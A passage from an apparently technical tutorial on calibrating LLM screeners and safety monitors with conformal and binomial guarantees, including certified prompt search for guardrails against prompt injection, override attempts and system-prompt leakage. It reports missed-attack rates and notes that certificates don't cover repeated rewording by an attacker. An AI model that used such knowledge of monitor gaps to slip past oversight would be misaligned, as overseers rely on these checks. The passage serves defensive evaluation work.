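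For continuous scores and independently drawn positives, the distribution of the realised rate has an exact form. Replace each positive's score by the share of all positives that score below it. A positive at the very bottom gets a value near 0, and one in the middle gets 0.5. These values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the original scores looked like. The realised false-exclusion rate is the value for the positive that sets the threshold, which is the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers. Its distribution is Beta(k, n + 1 − k), with

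mean = k / (n + 1) and variance = k(n + 1 − k) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2)).

With n = 100 and k = 5, the realised false-exclusion rate has a mean of 4.95% and a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. It falls between 2.0% and 8.9% for nine out of ten calibration sets.

The false-exclusion rate exceeds the 5% target for about 44% of calibration sets. It does so when the threshold lies above the lowest-scoring 5% of all positives. This happens exactly when at most four of the 100 calibration positives come from that group. The number that come from it has a binomial distribution, Bin(100, 0.05), so the probability is P(Bin(100, 0.05) ≤ 4) = 0.436. The average guarantee still holds because the thresholds from the other 56% of calibration sets exclude fewer positives than the target allows.

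*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) makes the same distinction. The average guarantee controls only the mean of the Beta distribution, but how often a user gets a bad calibration set depends on its tail.

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, measured this on images of colon tissue by setting a target error rate of 10% and recalibrating many times on separate sets of images. With 10 images in each set, the average error rate met the target, but 19% of the sets gave an error rate above 15%. With k = 1, the formula predicts 0.85¹⁰ = 19.7%. With 200 images in each set, these high error rates disappeared.

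Kladny and colleagues argue that the average guarantee assumes a fresh calibration set before each round of use, whereas a hospital would calibrate once. The criticism is fair for a safety monitor that runs for months on one threshold. It is weaker for an organisation that conducts hundreds of reviews and calibrates separately for each, because that organisation has an actual average across reviews and may care about it.

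The number of positives lost varies further from batch to batch. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) describes this as finite samples having an effect twice, in calibration and in use. Suppose a threshold has a realised false-exclusion rate of exactly 5% and a batch contains 40 positives. The screener loses two on average, but it has a 14% chance of losing four or more and an 87% chance of losing at least one.

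### A guarantee for the threshold actually chosen

A *high-probability guarantee* limits the chance of drawing a calibration set for which the realised false-exclusion rate exceeds α. The user picks a failure probability δ, such as 5%, and the guarantee keeps this chance at or below δ.

The binomial argument above gives the threshold. If the threshold is the k-th lowest calibration score, the realised rate exceeds α with probability P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k − 1). The user therefore chooses the largest k for which

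P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k − 1) ≤ δ.

When there are ties, the true probability is at most this large, so the guarantee still holds. With n = 100 and α = δ = 5%, the relevant probabilities are:

| Calibration positives below the threshold | k | Chance that the realised rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 3.7% |
| 2 | 3 | 11.8% |
| 4 | 5 | 43.6% |

The largest acceptable value is k = 2, which lowers the threshold in the earlier example from 0.31 to 0.11. This is the same as running the basic rule with a target of about 2% instead of 5%, since 2/101 is 1.98%.

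The next table compares the two guarantees for a 5% target, with δ = 5% for the high-probability version. The fourth column gives the realised rate that only one calibration set in 20 would exceed.

| Calibration positives | k, average guarantee | Chance of exceeding 5% | Rate exceeded by 1 set in 20 | k, high-probability guarantee | Mean rate, high-probability guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
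| 19 | 1 | 38% | 14.6% | none | – |
| 59 | 3 | 43% | 10.3% | 1 | 1.7% |
| 100 | 5 | 44% | 8.9% | 2 | 2.0% |
| 200 | 10 | 45% | 7.7% | 5 | 2.5% |
| 500 | 25 | 47% | 6.7% | 17 | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 48% | 6.2% | 39 | 3.9% |

Under the average guarantee, the chance of exceeding the target approaches one half as the calibration set grows, though the overshoots get smaller. This happens because the rule sets the expected false-exclusion rate almost exactly at the target, and the actual rate can fall on either side. The high-probability rule keeps a safety margin below the target. The margin narrows as the calibration set grows, so extra positives let the screener discard more.

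Schirmer and colleagues implemented both versions for safety monitors and recommend the high-probability one when a single violation has serious consequences and there are enough calibration examples.

#### The Clopper–Pearson bound

The high-probability rule is closely related to the one-sided *Clopper–Pearson* upper bound, a standard confidence limit for a proportion. If a screener misses x of n positives, the bound on its true miss rate is the value p for which P(Bin(n, p) ≤ x) = δ. If the true rate were higher than p, the probability of x or fewer misses would be below δ.

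For n = 100 and δ = 5%, the bound is 4.7% after one miss and 6.2% after two. A 5% target therefore allows one miss but not two, which again gives k = 2. In general, the high-probability rule picks the highest threshold whose Clopper–Pearson bound is at most α. Vovk notes the resemblance to error bounds from held-out test data, though he doesn't use the name Clopper–Pearson.

This bound normally applies to a screener whose threshold the user fixed before looking at the test data. Here the same positives can both set the threshold and support the bound, because n, α and δ determine k before anyone looks at the scores. Using those positives to choose the best of several prompts would need a further correction.

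The exact binomial calculation can work with far fewer positives than the simpler formula Vovk also gives, which is based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value. The simpler formula adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)) to the nominal error rate. For a 5% target with δ = 5%, this margin alone is larger than 5% until there are 600 positives, while the exact calculation can give a usable threshold with 59. Schirmer and colleagues used a sharper bound, Hoeffding–Bentkus, which also handles partial losses, but the exact binomial is at least as tight for a 0/1 loss.

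#### The Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm

In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016), Tong, Feng and Li arrived at the same rule from classification theory. In *Neyman–Pearson classification*, the user caps the rate of the more serious error and minimizes the rate of the other. They call their method an umbrella algorithm because it works with any classifier that produces a score. They count ranks from the opposite end, so k = 2 out of 100 is rank 99 in their notation.

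They tested the umbrella algorithm against the common practice of choosing the threshold that just meets the target on the available data. In a simulation with 1,000 datasets of 1,000 examples each and a 5% target, only about half of the thresholds chosen the common way had a true error rate below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation did no better. The umbrella algorithm with δ = 5% kept the true error rate below the target in at least 95% of the datasets, as the theory predicts.

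The algorithm sets aside half of the more important class to train the classifier. A prompted language model needs no such training, so a user can calibrate on nearly all the labelled positives, leaving out only those used to write the prompt.

#### A stronger assumption

The high-probability guarantee requires independent draws from one distribution. Exchangeability is enough for the average guarantee, but Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates explain that it doesn't ensure the calibration scores resemble the wider distribution.

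This affects reviews that calibrate on a random part of a fixed pool, because those draws are exchangeable but not independent. The user can replace the binomial with the hypergeometric distribution, which describes sampling without replacement. If the pool has many times more positives than the calibration set, the two distributions give nearly the same result.

### Minimum numbers of positives

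Both rules require k to be at least 1. Otherwise the screener can't exclude anything.

For the average guarantee, that means α(n + 1) ≥ 1, or n ≥ 1/α − 1. A 5% target requires 19 positives and a 1% target requires 99.

For the high-probability guarantee, the most cautious usable threshold is the lowest calibration score. Its realised rate exceeds α only if all n positives avoid the lowest-scoring fraction α, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. Requiring this to be at most δ gives

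n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

With α = δ = 5%, the formula gives 58.4, so the user needs 59 positives. Lowering α to 1% gives 298.1, so the user needs 299.

| Target rate α | Average guarantee | δ = 10% | δ = 5% | δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 19 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 49 | 114 | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 | 299 | 459 |

At δ = 5%, the number of known positives needed is about 3/α. Halving the target rate α roughly doubles this number, and so does cutting δ from 10% to 1%. Reducing δ therefore takes far fewer additional positives than reducing α by the same factor.

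Tong, Feng and Li state that a user needs 45 examples for α = 10% and δ = 5%, and 29 for α = 5% and δ = 10%, but their own formula gives 29 for the first case and 45 for the second. Bedi and colleagues give a minimum of 19 documents for a high-probability guarantee, which is correct for their target of 15%. An average guarantee at 5% also needs 19 positives, but this match is a coincidence.

These minimums can be hard to meet. The review team that set aside 1,000 records for calibration would have about 20 positives, just enough for an average guarantee at 5% and a third of what the high-probability version needs. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, describe a lung cancer dataset with 31 cases of the rarer type, mesothelioma. A high-probability guarantee at 5% would need 59 such cases just to set the threshold. They remove the minimum by assuming that the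 data in both classes follow bell curves with the same spread, but the guarantee is then no longer distribution-free.

Using only the minimum number of positives also makes the threshold depend on a single text. With k = 1, if any positive scores 0, the threshold is 0 and the screener can't exclude anything. With more positives, k is larger and the rule can disregard a few very low scores.

Kladny and colleagues consider high-probability guarantees practically meaningful only for very large calibration sets. The tables suggest this is too pessimistic for screening. With 200 calibration positives, a user can be 95% sure that the false-exclusion rate is at most 5%, even with a threshold that excludes four of them. Whether 200 counts as large depends on how rare positives are and how much they cost to label.

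### Limits of both guarantees

Neither guarantee applies to an individual text. A 5% target doesn't limit the share of excluded abstracts that are relevant, so an excluded abstract's chance of being relevant may be higher or lower than 5%. A relevant abstract on an unusual topic may also have less than a 95% chance of being kept, because the screener can exclude nearly every relevant abstract of that kind and still meet the target if there are few of them.

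A stronger guarantee, one that held for each possible text separately, would prevent the screener from discarding much of the pool. Suppose a method guaranteed, with no assumptions about the data, that it would keep any given positive text with probability at least 95%. A theorem in Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates's textbook implies that, for texts that practically never recur word for word, the method would have to keep each text, positive or negative, with probability at least 95%. It could then discard at most 5% of the pool on average, because a finite calibration set can't rule out that texts exactly like a given one are positives that the screener happens to score badly.

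Subgroups raise the same problem on a larger scale. An overall rate of 5% could combine 2% for records in English with 17% for records in other languages, if a fifth of the positives are in other languages. In Vovk's email experiment, calibrating on all the messages together gave an error rate of 6.7% for messages with few dollar signs and 2.9% for messages with many. Bedi and colleagues state that their guarantees don't hold separately for each document or subgroup.

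Users can calibrate separately for groups they define in advance, and the proof then applies within each group. But each group needs its own positives. A high-probability guarantee at 5% for each of four languages would require at least 59 positives per language, or 236 in total. Bounding all four rates at once with the same overall δ would require more.

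## Certifying prompts and several settings at once

Some screeners give only a decision, not a score. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* that safety filters often return just a flag or a coarse severity level. A yes-or-no answer still fits the threshold rules if "keep" counts as a score of 1 and "exclude" as 0. With 100 calibration positives and k = 2, the threshold is 1 if the screener missed at most one of them, and the user can rely on its decisions. If it missed two or more, the threshold is 0 and the user can't exclude anything.

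The method has become a pass-or-fail test. A user whose screener fails has no threshold to lower, but can rewrite the prompt and try again. Each new attempt on the same calibration set is another chance for a bad prompt to pass by luck.

### The best of 20 prompts

Suppose a user writes 20 prompts, all of which truly miss slightly more than 5% of positives. At a 5% target, none of them should pass. Tested on 100 calibration positives, any one of these prompts has a 3.7% chance of missing at most one and passing anyway. If the prompts made their errors independently, the chance that at least one passed would be

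1 − (1 − 0.037)²⁰ = 53%.

A user who keeps the prompt with the fewest misses would think the chance that its miss rate exceeds the target was below 5%, when it would be about 53% if the prompts' misses were independent. Prompts for the same model tend to miss the same texts, which lowers that chance by an amount the user doesn't know. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns social scientists about the same effect, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

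One remedy is to choose the prompt using other labelled texts and test only that prompt on the calibration set. The other is to test all 20 prompts and make each test stricter.

### When trying many settings costs nothing

A *setting* is anything the user can choose, such as a prompt, a threshold or a combination of the two. A user who varies only the threshold can try as many values as they like without a stricter test. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) proved this for classifiers that return a set of possible labels, but the argument works for any error that only grows as the threshold rises.

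The user computes an upper confidence bound on the false-exclusion rate at each threshold, starts from the most cautious threshold and moves up until the bound reaches α. The true rate can only rise along the way, so it crosses α at a single point. The procedure selects a threshold whose true rate exceeds α only if it passes that point, which requires the bound there to be wrong. A bound at one fixed point is wrong with probability at most δ. For 0/1 losses and the exact binomial bound, this procedure gives the high-probability rule from the previous section.

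### Learn then Test

Prompts have no such order, since nobody knows in advance which of two prompts misses more. Some error rates also go up and down as the threshold moves. The error among exclusions is one, because raising the threshold can add mostly negatives to the discard pile and bring the rate down. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, handle these cases by treating each setting as a hypothesis to test:

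1. List the N settings before looking at the calibration set.
2. For each setting, take as the null hypothesis that its error rate is above α.
3. Compute a p-value, which for a screener that misses x of n positives is P(Bin(n, α) ≤ x). This is the chance of so few misses if the true rate were exactly α.
4. Certify every setting whose p-value is at most δ/N.

Dividing δ by N is the *Bonferroni correction*. Each bad setting has at most a δ/N chance of passing, so the chance that at least one bad setting passes is at most N × δ/N = δ, however much the settings' errors overlap. If no setting passes, the user gets no certified setting.

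Since the guarantee covers all the certified settings at once, the user can choose freely among them, even with the same data. A review team can pick the certified prompt that discards the most records. With 200 calibration positives, a 5% target and δ = 5%, the test works out as follows:

| Misses among 200 positives | p-value | Passes as the only prompt (5%) | Passes as one of 20 (0.25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
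| 2 | 0.23% | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.90% | yes | no |
| 4 | 2.6% | yes | no |
| 5 | 6.2% | no | no |

The correction also raises the minimum number of positives. At a 5% target, testing one prompt takes at least 59 positives and testing 20 takes at least 117, because even a prompt with no misses must have a p-value of 0.25% or less when 20 are tested. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) gives a similar minimum for a test of language models' answers. With ten cut-offs, a 10% target and δ = 10%, certifying anything takes 44 error-free answers, compared with 22 for a single cut-off. But the minimum grows only with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so testing 1,000 prompts instead of 20 would raise it from 117 to 194.

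With plenty of data, the loss is small. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) compared Learn then Test, applied to 20 candidates, with its own method on question-answering tasks. Learn then Test let the models answer more questions than the paper's method did in 51 of 60 comparisons, and fewer in six.

Choosing one prompt on half the positives and testing it on the other half is about as strict as testing all 20 prompts on every positive with a correction for multiple testing. With 200 positives, the chosen prompt can miss at most one of the remaining 100 and still pass, while the corrected test allows two misses in 200. The advantage of testing all 20 is that another prompt may pass if the preferred one fails.

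#### Testing in a fixed order

*Fixed-sequence testing* avoids the division by N. The user puts the settings in order, tests each at the full δ and stops at the first failure. As with the threshold scan, the procedure can certify a bad setting only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which has probability at most δ.

The user must fix the order without looking at the calibration set, for example by ranking the prompts by their misses on the texts used to write them. With a good order, every prompt tested is allowed four misses among 200. If the order is bad, an early failure ends the test before it reaches the best prompt. Users who are unsure of the order can start at several points in it and divide δ by the number of starting points.

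#### Prompts with thresholds, and several limits

If the screener does give scores, the user can combine both ideas by setting a threshold for each of 20 prompts with the high-probability rule at δ/20, then keeping the prompt that discards the most texts. With 200 positives, each threshold is the third-lowest calibration score instead of the fifth-lowest.

A user may also want to limit two error rates, such as at most 5% of positives missed and at most 20% of negatives flagged. A setting must then pass a test for each limit. The user does not need to divide δ further, because a setting that breaks either limit can pass only if the test for that limit makes an error.

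### Losses that are not 0 or 1

The binomial calculation requires every loss to be 0 or 1, but a safety team might want partial losses. It might count a missed weapons request as 1 and a missed insult as 0.1, or treat each conversation as one example whose loss is the share of its harmful messages that the monitor missed. Three bounds cover any loss between 0 and 1. In the formulas, L̄ is the average loss on n calibration examples and s is the standard deviation of those losses.

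- *Hoeffding's bound* adds the margin from the previous section, √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)), to L̄. It ignores how much the losses vary.
- The *empirical Bernstein bound* is L̄ + s√(2 ln(2/δ) / n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)). It is tighter when the losses vary little, but the last term is large for small n.
- The *betting bound* has no simple formula and is usually the tightest.

With 500 examples, an average loss of 2%, a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and δ = 5%, Hoeffding's bound is 7.5% and the Bernstein bound is 4.3%.

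*Conformal Calibration* (2025) explains betting by analogy with roulette, where a player who makes money on average has shown that the wheel isn't fair. To test the claim that the average loss is at least r, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and bets before each calibration example that its loss will be below r. Each example multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + b(r − loss), where the stake b depends only on earlier examples. If the claim is true, the game doesn't favour the gambler, and the chance of ever reaching 1/δ units is at most δ. With δ = 5%, reaching 20 units therefore rules out the claim. The bound is the lowest r for which the gambler can rule out the claim.

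In simulations by Bates and colleagues, the betting bound was the tightest for every graded loss they tried, and they recommend it for all such losses. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* compared it with Hoeffding's and Bernstein's bounds on 716 combinations of model, task, score and target, with targets of up to 20%. The betting bound certified 80 combinations, Bernstein's 72 and Hoeffding's 51. When only a tenth of the data went to calibration, the betting bound certified more than twice as many as Bernstein's. At a looser target of 30%, Hoeffding's bound certified 42 and the betting bound 41. Most combinations failed under every bound because the models made too many errors, so a tighter bound can't make up for a weak screener.

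Betting also suits tests run in rounds. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) recommends p-values for a single test of fixed size and betting evidence for sequential tests. *Conformal Calibration* describes an adaptive version of Learn then Test that drops weak settings after a few rounds, which saves model calls when there are many candidates.

### Certifying a fixed set of prompts

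In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023) applied these tests to prompts. Their method computes an upper bound on the chosen risk for each prompt and certifies those whose bound is below the limit. In one experiment, they compared 20 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model) for a chatbot on 3,500 user queries. They required at least 92.5% of replies to have a toxicity score of 0.05 or less. The prompt with the most helpful replies failed this requirement on new queries, while the most helpful certified prompt met it.

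Jawad and colleagues do the same for a safety monitor that answers only BLOCK or ALLOW. Their *missed-attack rate* is the false-exclusion rate with attacks as the positives. The *benign pass rate* is the share of harmless texts that the monitor lets through, or one minus the false-alarm rate. They seek the prompt with the highest benign pass rate among those whose missed-attack rate is certifiably below the target.

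Their first method, CPS (certified prompt search), starts by running GEPA, a prompt optimiser that uses a language model to rewrite prompts in response to errors. GEPA runs on 20 random samples of the training texts and produces 20 prompts. CPS then tests all 20 on a separate certification set, using Clopper–Pearson bounds at δ/20 (the Bonferroni correction), and returns the certified prompt that passes the most benign texts.

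They tested it on four datasets, splitting each at random into 20% for training, 60% for certification and 20% for the final test:

| Dataset | What the monitor should block | Attacks for certification | Attacks in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | instructions hidden in outside content | 903 | 294 |
| Deepset | direct attempts to override the model's instructions | 149 | 55 |
| System-prompt leakage | replies that reveal a confidential system prompt | 140 | 52 |
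| Sensitive information | replies that disclose private data | 889 | 306 |

### Searching with a reusable holdout

CPS can only certify prompts that are already in its pool. If none of them passes, the user might look at which certification attacks they missed and write new prompts to catch those attacks. A new prompt could then score perfectly on the certification set just by describing the missed attacks, and might do no better on new attacks. The Bonferroni correction doesn't fix this, because it is valid only if the user listed the prompts in advance.

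A fresh certification set for every new prompt would solve this, but 40 prompts would need 40 sets. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, developed an alternative called Guess and Check, which keeps one holdout set and limits how much information the search gets from it. Jawad and colleagues built their second method, CRISP, around it.

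CRISP starts from a simple prompt and makes up to two new ones in each of 20 rounds. A language model rewrites the best certified prompt so that it stops blocking certain harmless training texts, and rewrites the most promising uncertified prompt so that it catches training attacks it had missed. Each new prompt then goes through Guess and Check:

1. *Guess.* Compute an upper bound on the missed-attack rate from the training attacks. If this is above the target, reject the prompt without touching the holdout.
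2. *Check.* Compute the same kind of bound on the holdout attacks. If the training bound is the higher of the two, report the training bound. The search then learns only that the check succeeded.
3. *Round.* Otherwise, report the holdout miss rate rounded to a coarse grid, plus a safety margin, and count a failed check. When the margin leaves no room for rounding, the search stops.

The proof relies on the search getting only limited information from the holdout. With the training data and the rewriting model's random choices held fixed, each later prompt depends only on the earlier check results, and each check has a limited number of possible results. In principle, every prompt the search might produce could therefore be listed before anyone sees the holdout. The method divides δ among the checks of all the listed prompts, much as Bonferroni divides it among 20 prompts, but gives the largest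 shares to early checks.

The shares shrink quickly, which matters for small datasets. Deepset has only 58 training attacks. At a 10% target and δ = 10%, the first prompt to reach the holdout can miss one of them, and the next three can't miss any. A fifth prompt would fail even if it caught every training attack, so the holdout can check at most four prompts.

### Results at three targets

Jawad and colleagues set δ at 10% and used two small OpenAI models as monitors. The table gives results on the test attacks and benign texts of the two prompt-injection datasets. A dash means the method certified nothing. "Starting prompt" is the simple instruction that both methods started from.

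| Monitor and target | Method | BIPIA: attacks missed | BIPIA: benign passed | Deepset: attacks missed | Deepset: benign passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, no target | Starting prompt | 60% | 90% | 29% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini, 10% | CPS | 6% | 84% | – | – |
| | CRISP | 2% | 58% | 2% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini, 20% | CPS | 12% | 86% | 5% | 97% |
| | CRISP | 11% | 86% | 13% | 95% |
| GPT-4o mini, 30% | CPS | 25% | 88% | 16% | 96% |
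| | CRISP | 20% | 86% | 11% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, no target | Starting prompt | 38% | 93% | 35% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, 10% | CPS | – | – | – | – |
| | CRISP | 1% | 78% | 4% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, 20% | CPS | – | – | 9% | 99% |
| | CRISP | 14% | 85% | 5% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, 30% | CPS | 17% | 86% | 15% | 100% |
| | CRISP | 18% | 89% | 9% | 100% |

All 20 certified prompts stayed below their targets on the test attacks. CPS certified no prompt in four of the twelve settings, while CRISP certified one in every setting.

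The four failures seem to have two causes. On Deepset, the certification set was too small. With 149 attacks and 20 prompts, a prompt can miss at most five attacks (3.4%) and still pass at a 10% target. The prompts CPS chose at the 20% target missed 5% and 9% of the test attacks, so they may well have met the 10% target even though CPS couldn't prove it. On BIPIA, which has 903 attacks for certification, the problem was the pool of prompts. A prompt could miss about 16.5% of those attacks and still pass at a 20% target, but none of the 20 prompts for GPT-5.4 mini did that well. The prompt CPS chose at the 30% target missed 17% of the test attacks, so the pool probably came close.

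Prompts that catch more attacks can also block more harmless texts. With GPT-5.4 mini on BIPIA, the starting prompt blocked 7% of harmless texts and missed 38% of attacks. CRISP's prompt for the 10% target missed only 1% of attacks but blocked 22% of harmless texts, which would be too many for most products. Relaxing the target to 30% halved the share of harmless texts blocked to 11%. On Deepset, the same model passed at least 94% of harmless texts at every target.

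CRISP isn't always better than CPS. With GPT-4o mini on BIPIA at the 10% target, CRISP's prompt blocked 42% of harmless texts, compared with 16% for CPS. CRISP's prompt missed only 2% of attacks, well under the target, probably partly because the first step of Guess and Check is strict. A user could run both methods with δ/2 each and keep whichever certified prompt passes more harmless texts.

Jawad and colleagues used only GPT-5.4 mini and a 30% target on the other two datasets. On system-prompt leakage, CPS missed 21% of attacks and passed 78% of benign replies, while CRISP missed 8% and passed 60%. On sensitive information, CPS missed 15% and passed 97%, while CRISP missed 22% and passed 96%. Ordinary prompt optimisers, which maximise accuracy and offer no guarantee, did about as well in these two tests, so certification gave the user assurance about a prompt but did not produce a better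 one. ProTeGi, for example, missed 15% of the leakage attacks and passed 78% of benign replies.

One test split can't show how often the guarantee fails, so the researchers also ran CRISP with GPT-4o mini on 50 random redraws of BIPIA. At a 20% target, it certified a prompt in 49 redraws, and all 49 prompts stayed below the target on the test attacks. At a 30% target, it certified a prompt in all 50, and all 50 stayed below the target. With δ = 10%, up to about five failures would have been acceptable. The average missed-attack rates were 9% and 15%, around half the targets, so the method is more conservative than necessary. The redraws come from the same pool of about 1,500 attacks and overlap heavily, so they are weaker evidence than 50 separate datasets.

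CRISP also doesn't need many rounds. In a longer run with GPT-5.4 mini on BIPIA at a 20% target, one rewrite produced a certified prompt, which passed 50% of benign test texts. After ten rounds the chosen prompt passed 83%, and another 30 rounds didn't change it.

These targets are loose for a safety monitor, but the datasets couldn't support much stricter ones. At a 1% target with 20 prompts, a prompt could miss at most one of BIPIA's 903 certification attacks and still be certified, and Deepset would need at least 528 attacks, up from 149, to certify anything. The certificate also covers only one attempt per attack, not repeated attempts by an attacker who keeps rewording a blocked message.

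The experiments used a temperature of 0, but CPS can also certify a prompt whose answers are random. The missed-attack rate then averages over the model's randomness as well as over the attacks.

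## Finding and labelling the calibration positives

With δ = 5%, a high-probability guarantee needs 59 calibration positives at a 5% target and 299 at a 1% target. Collecting them by labelling random texts is slow when *prevalence*, the share of all texts that are positives, is low. The table gives the average number of labels needed.

| Prevalence | Labels for 59 positives | Labels for 299 positives |
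|---|---|---|
| 10% | 590 | 2,990 |
| 2% | 2,950 | 14,950 |
| 1% | 5,900 | 29,900 |
| 0.1% | 59,000 | 299,000 |

At 2% prevalence, a user who labels 2,950 texts has nearly an even chance of finding fewer than the 59 positives needed. To be 95% sure of finding enough, the user would have to label about 3,600.

Positives can be even rarer in real collections. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes a document category with a prevalence of 0.21%, where a random sample of 9,378 documents would yield only about 20 relevant ones, and a sample of 23,445 only about 50. Small collections may not contain enough positives at all. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) proves that no method can guarantee a recall target and still filter well when a dataset has few positives.

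The threshold depends only on positives, but the guarantee requires the calibration positives to be representative of all the positives the screener will be applied to, including the hard ones. Positives collected wherever they are plentiful may not meet this requirement.

### Positives from an earlier search

Suppose 100,000 texts contain 2,000 positives. A keyword search found 1,600 of them and missed the other 400, which have unusual wording. A team draws 200 calibration positives at random from the 1,600 and applies the high-probability rule to a new screener, with a 5% target. The threshold is the fifth-lowest of the 200 scores, and it happens to exclude 2.5% of the positives that the keyword search found. The unusual wording also lowers the new screener's scores, so the threshold excludes 30% of the positives that the search missed.

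| | Found by keyword search | Missed by keyword search | All positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Excluded by the new screener | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| False-exclusion rate | 2.5% | 30% | 8% |

The team believes the false-exclusion rate is at most 5%, but it is 8%. A second test on more keyword positives wouldn't reveal the problem, and calibrating on more of them would make it worse, because the safety margin would shrink and the threshold would rise.

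In general, if the earlier search missed a fraction m of the positives, and the new screener excludes a fraction a of those it found and b of those it missed, the false-exclusion rate is

(1 − m)a + mb.

The bound still holds if b is no larger than a, for example when the earlier search's misses are independent of the new screener's scores. Independence is unlikely when the search and the screener rely on the same words. In the worst case, b is 1. A team that knows m is at most 2% can cover this case by calibrating to a target of 3% instead of 5%, but no target is strict enough if m is 20%.

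To learn m, the team has to label some of the texts that the earlier search discarded. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that this is necessary. In one of their examples, a keyword filter picks sentences about diversity policy out of company reports for people to label. The labels on the selected sentences would be the same whether the rest of the reports contained no relevant sentences or thousands, so no analysis of those labels can distinguish the two cases.

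Safety teams face the same problem when their known positives are conversations that an older monitor flagged or users reported. *ConformalGuard* describes a similar bias in confirmed legitimate emails, which come from automatic clearance, analysts' reviews and customers' confirmations. The researchers recommend matching the calibration set to the test data on visible features, such as the share of emails with full headers. Matching may reduce the bias, but it can't add positives that nobody found.

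### Active learning and synthetic positives

In *active learning*, a classifier selects which texts people label next and is retrained on their labels. If it selects the texts most likely to be relevant, it finds mostly easy positives, and a threshold based on them will be too high. If it selects the texts it classifies with the least confidence, it may find too many hard positives, which would make the threshold too low. *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime* (2019) found that performance estimates from actively chosen samples can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Positives found this way are still useful for training and prompt writing.

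When real attacks are rare, a language model can also write synthetic positives, but a threshold set on them bounds the false-exclusion rate only for similar messages. If the synthetic messages are more openly harmful than real ones, the bound will be too low for real messages. Sixty paraphrases of six real messages count as 60 positives in the formulas but carry little more information than the original six.

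One check is to train a classifier to distinguish the synthetic positives from real ones. If it succeeds, the two sets aren't exchangeable, but the difference affects the bound only if it changes the screener's scores. *ConformalGuard* dropped one synthetic email collection that turned out to be a test suite for security holes in email software, not a set of phishing emails.

### Sampling with known probabilities

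A user can safely label some kinds of text more often than others if every text has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The user then weights each labelled text by the inverse of that chance, so a text with a 1 in 10 chance counts ten times.

*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) applies this weighting to software that identifies patients with a given condition from hospital records. Researchers often check every patient the software flags but few or none of the others, so they can't measure how many it misses. Tang and colleagues check all the flagged patients and a random sample of the rest. In simulations, this greatly reduced the bias from partial verification.

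Weighted estimates are right on average but can be noisy. The screener from the first section kept 190 positives and excluded 10 among 7,850 discarded texts. If a team reads everything the screener kept and a random tenth of what it excluded, it will find one missed positive on average. That positive counts as ten, which gives the correct rate of 10 / 200 = 5%. But the team has a 35% chance of finding none and estimating 0%, and a 7% chance of finding three or more and estimating about 14% or higher. Tang and colleagues' formula gives a variance of zero when the sample contains no missed positives, so a user who needs a bound should use an exact method.

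*Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies* (Kang, Gan and colleagues, 2020) uses unequal sampling to set thresholds. Its method, SUPG, draws 90% of its sample with probabilities proportional to the square root of the score and the other 10% uniformly, in case the scores are poor. It estimates recall as the fraction of the sampled positives' total weight that lies above the threshold. The square root is the best choice for calibrated scores. Sampling in proportion to the score itself usually did no better than uniform sampling.

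SUPG's guarantee relies on a large-sample approximation. Kang and colleagues found it reliable with more than 100 labels, but Zeighami and colleagues found cases in which SUPG missed its target more than 75% of the time with δ set at 10%. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024) presents a finite-sample alternative that combines inverse weighting with a betting method and requires every text's labelling probability to be above a set minimum.

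Sampling across the whole range of scores can also make the threshold more stable. *Ensemble Threshold Calibration for Stable Sensitivity Control* (Daras, 2025) did this for a map-matching task and combined several threshold estimates. On one dataset with a 90% recall target, the standard deviation of recall between runs was 1.3 percentage points, versus 5.0 for a simpler method using random samples. But a stable threshold can still miss its target, and on the largest dataset average recall was slightly below all three targets.

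Clever sampling can reduce the number of labels only so far. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that ruling out m missed positives among N₀ excluded texts takes on the order of N₀/m labels from those texts, even if the user chooses them adaptively and labels everything the screener kept. A random sample with no positives must contain about 3N₀/m texts to rule them out with 95% confidence. Suppose a million texts include 20,000 positives, so a 5% target allows 1,000 misses. If the screener excludes 800,000 texts, the sample needs about 2,400 labels, not much less than the 2,950 it takes to find 59 positives by random sampling.

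### Errors in the labels

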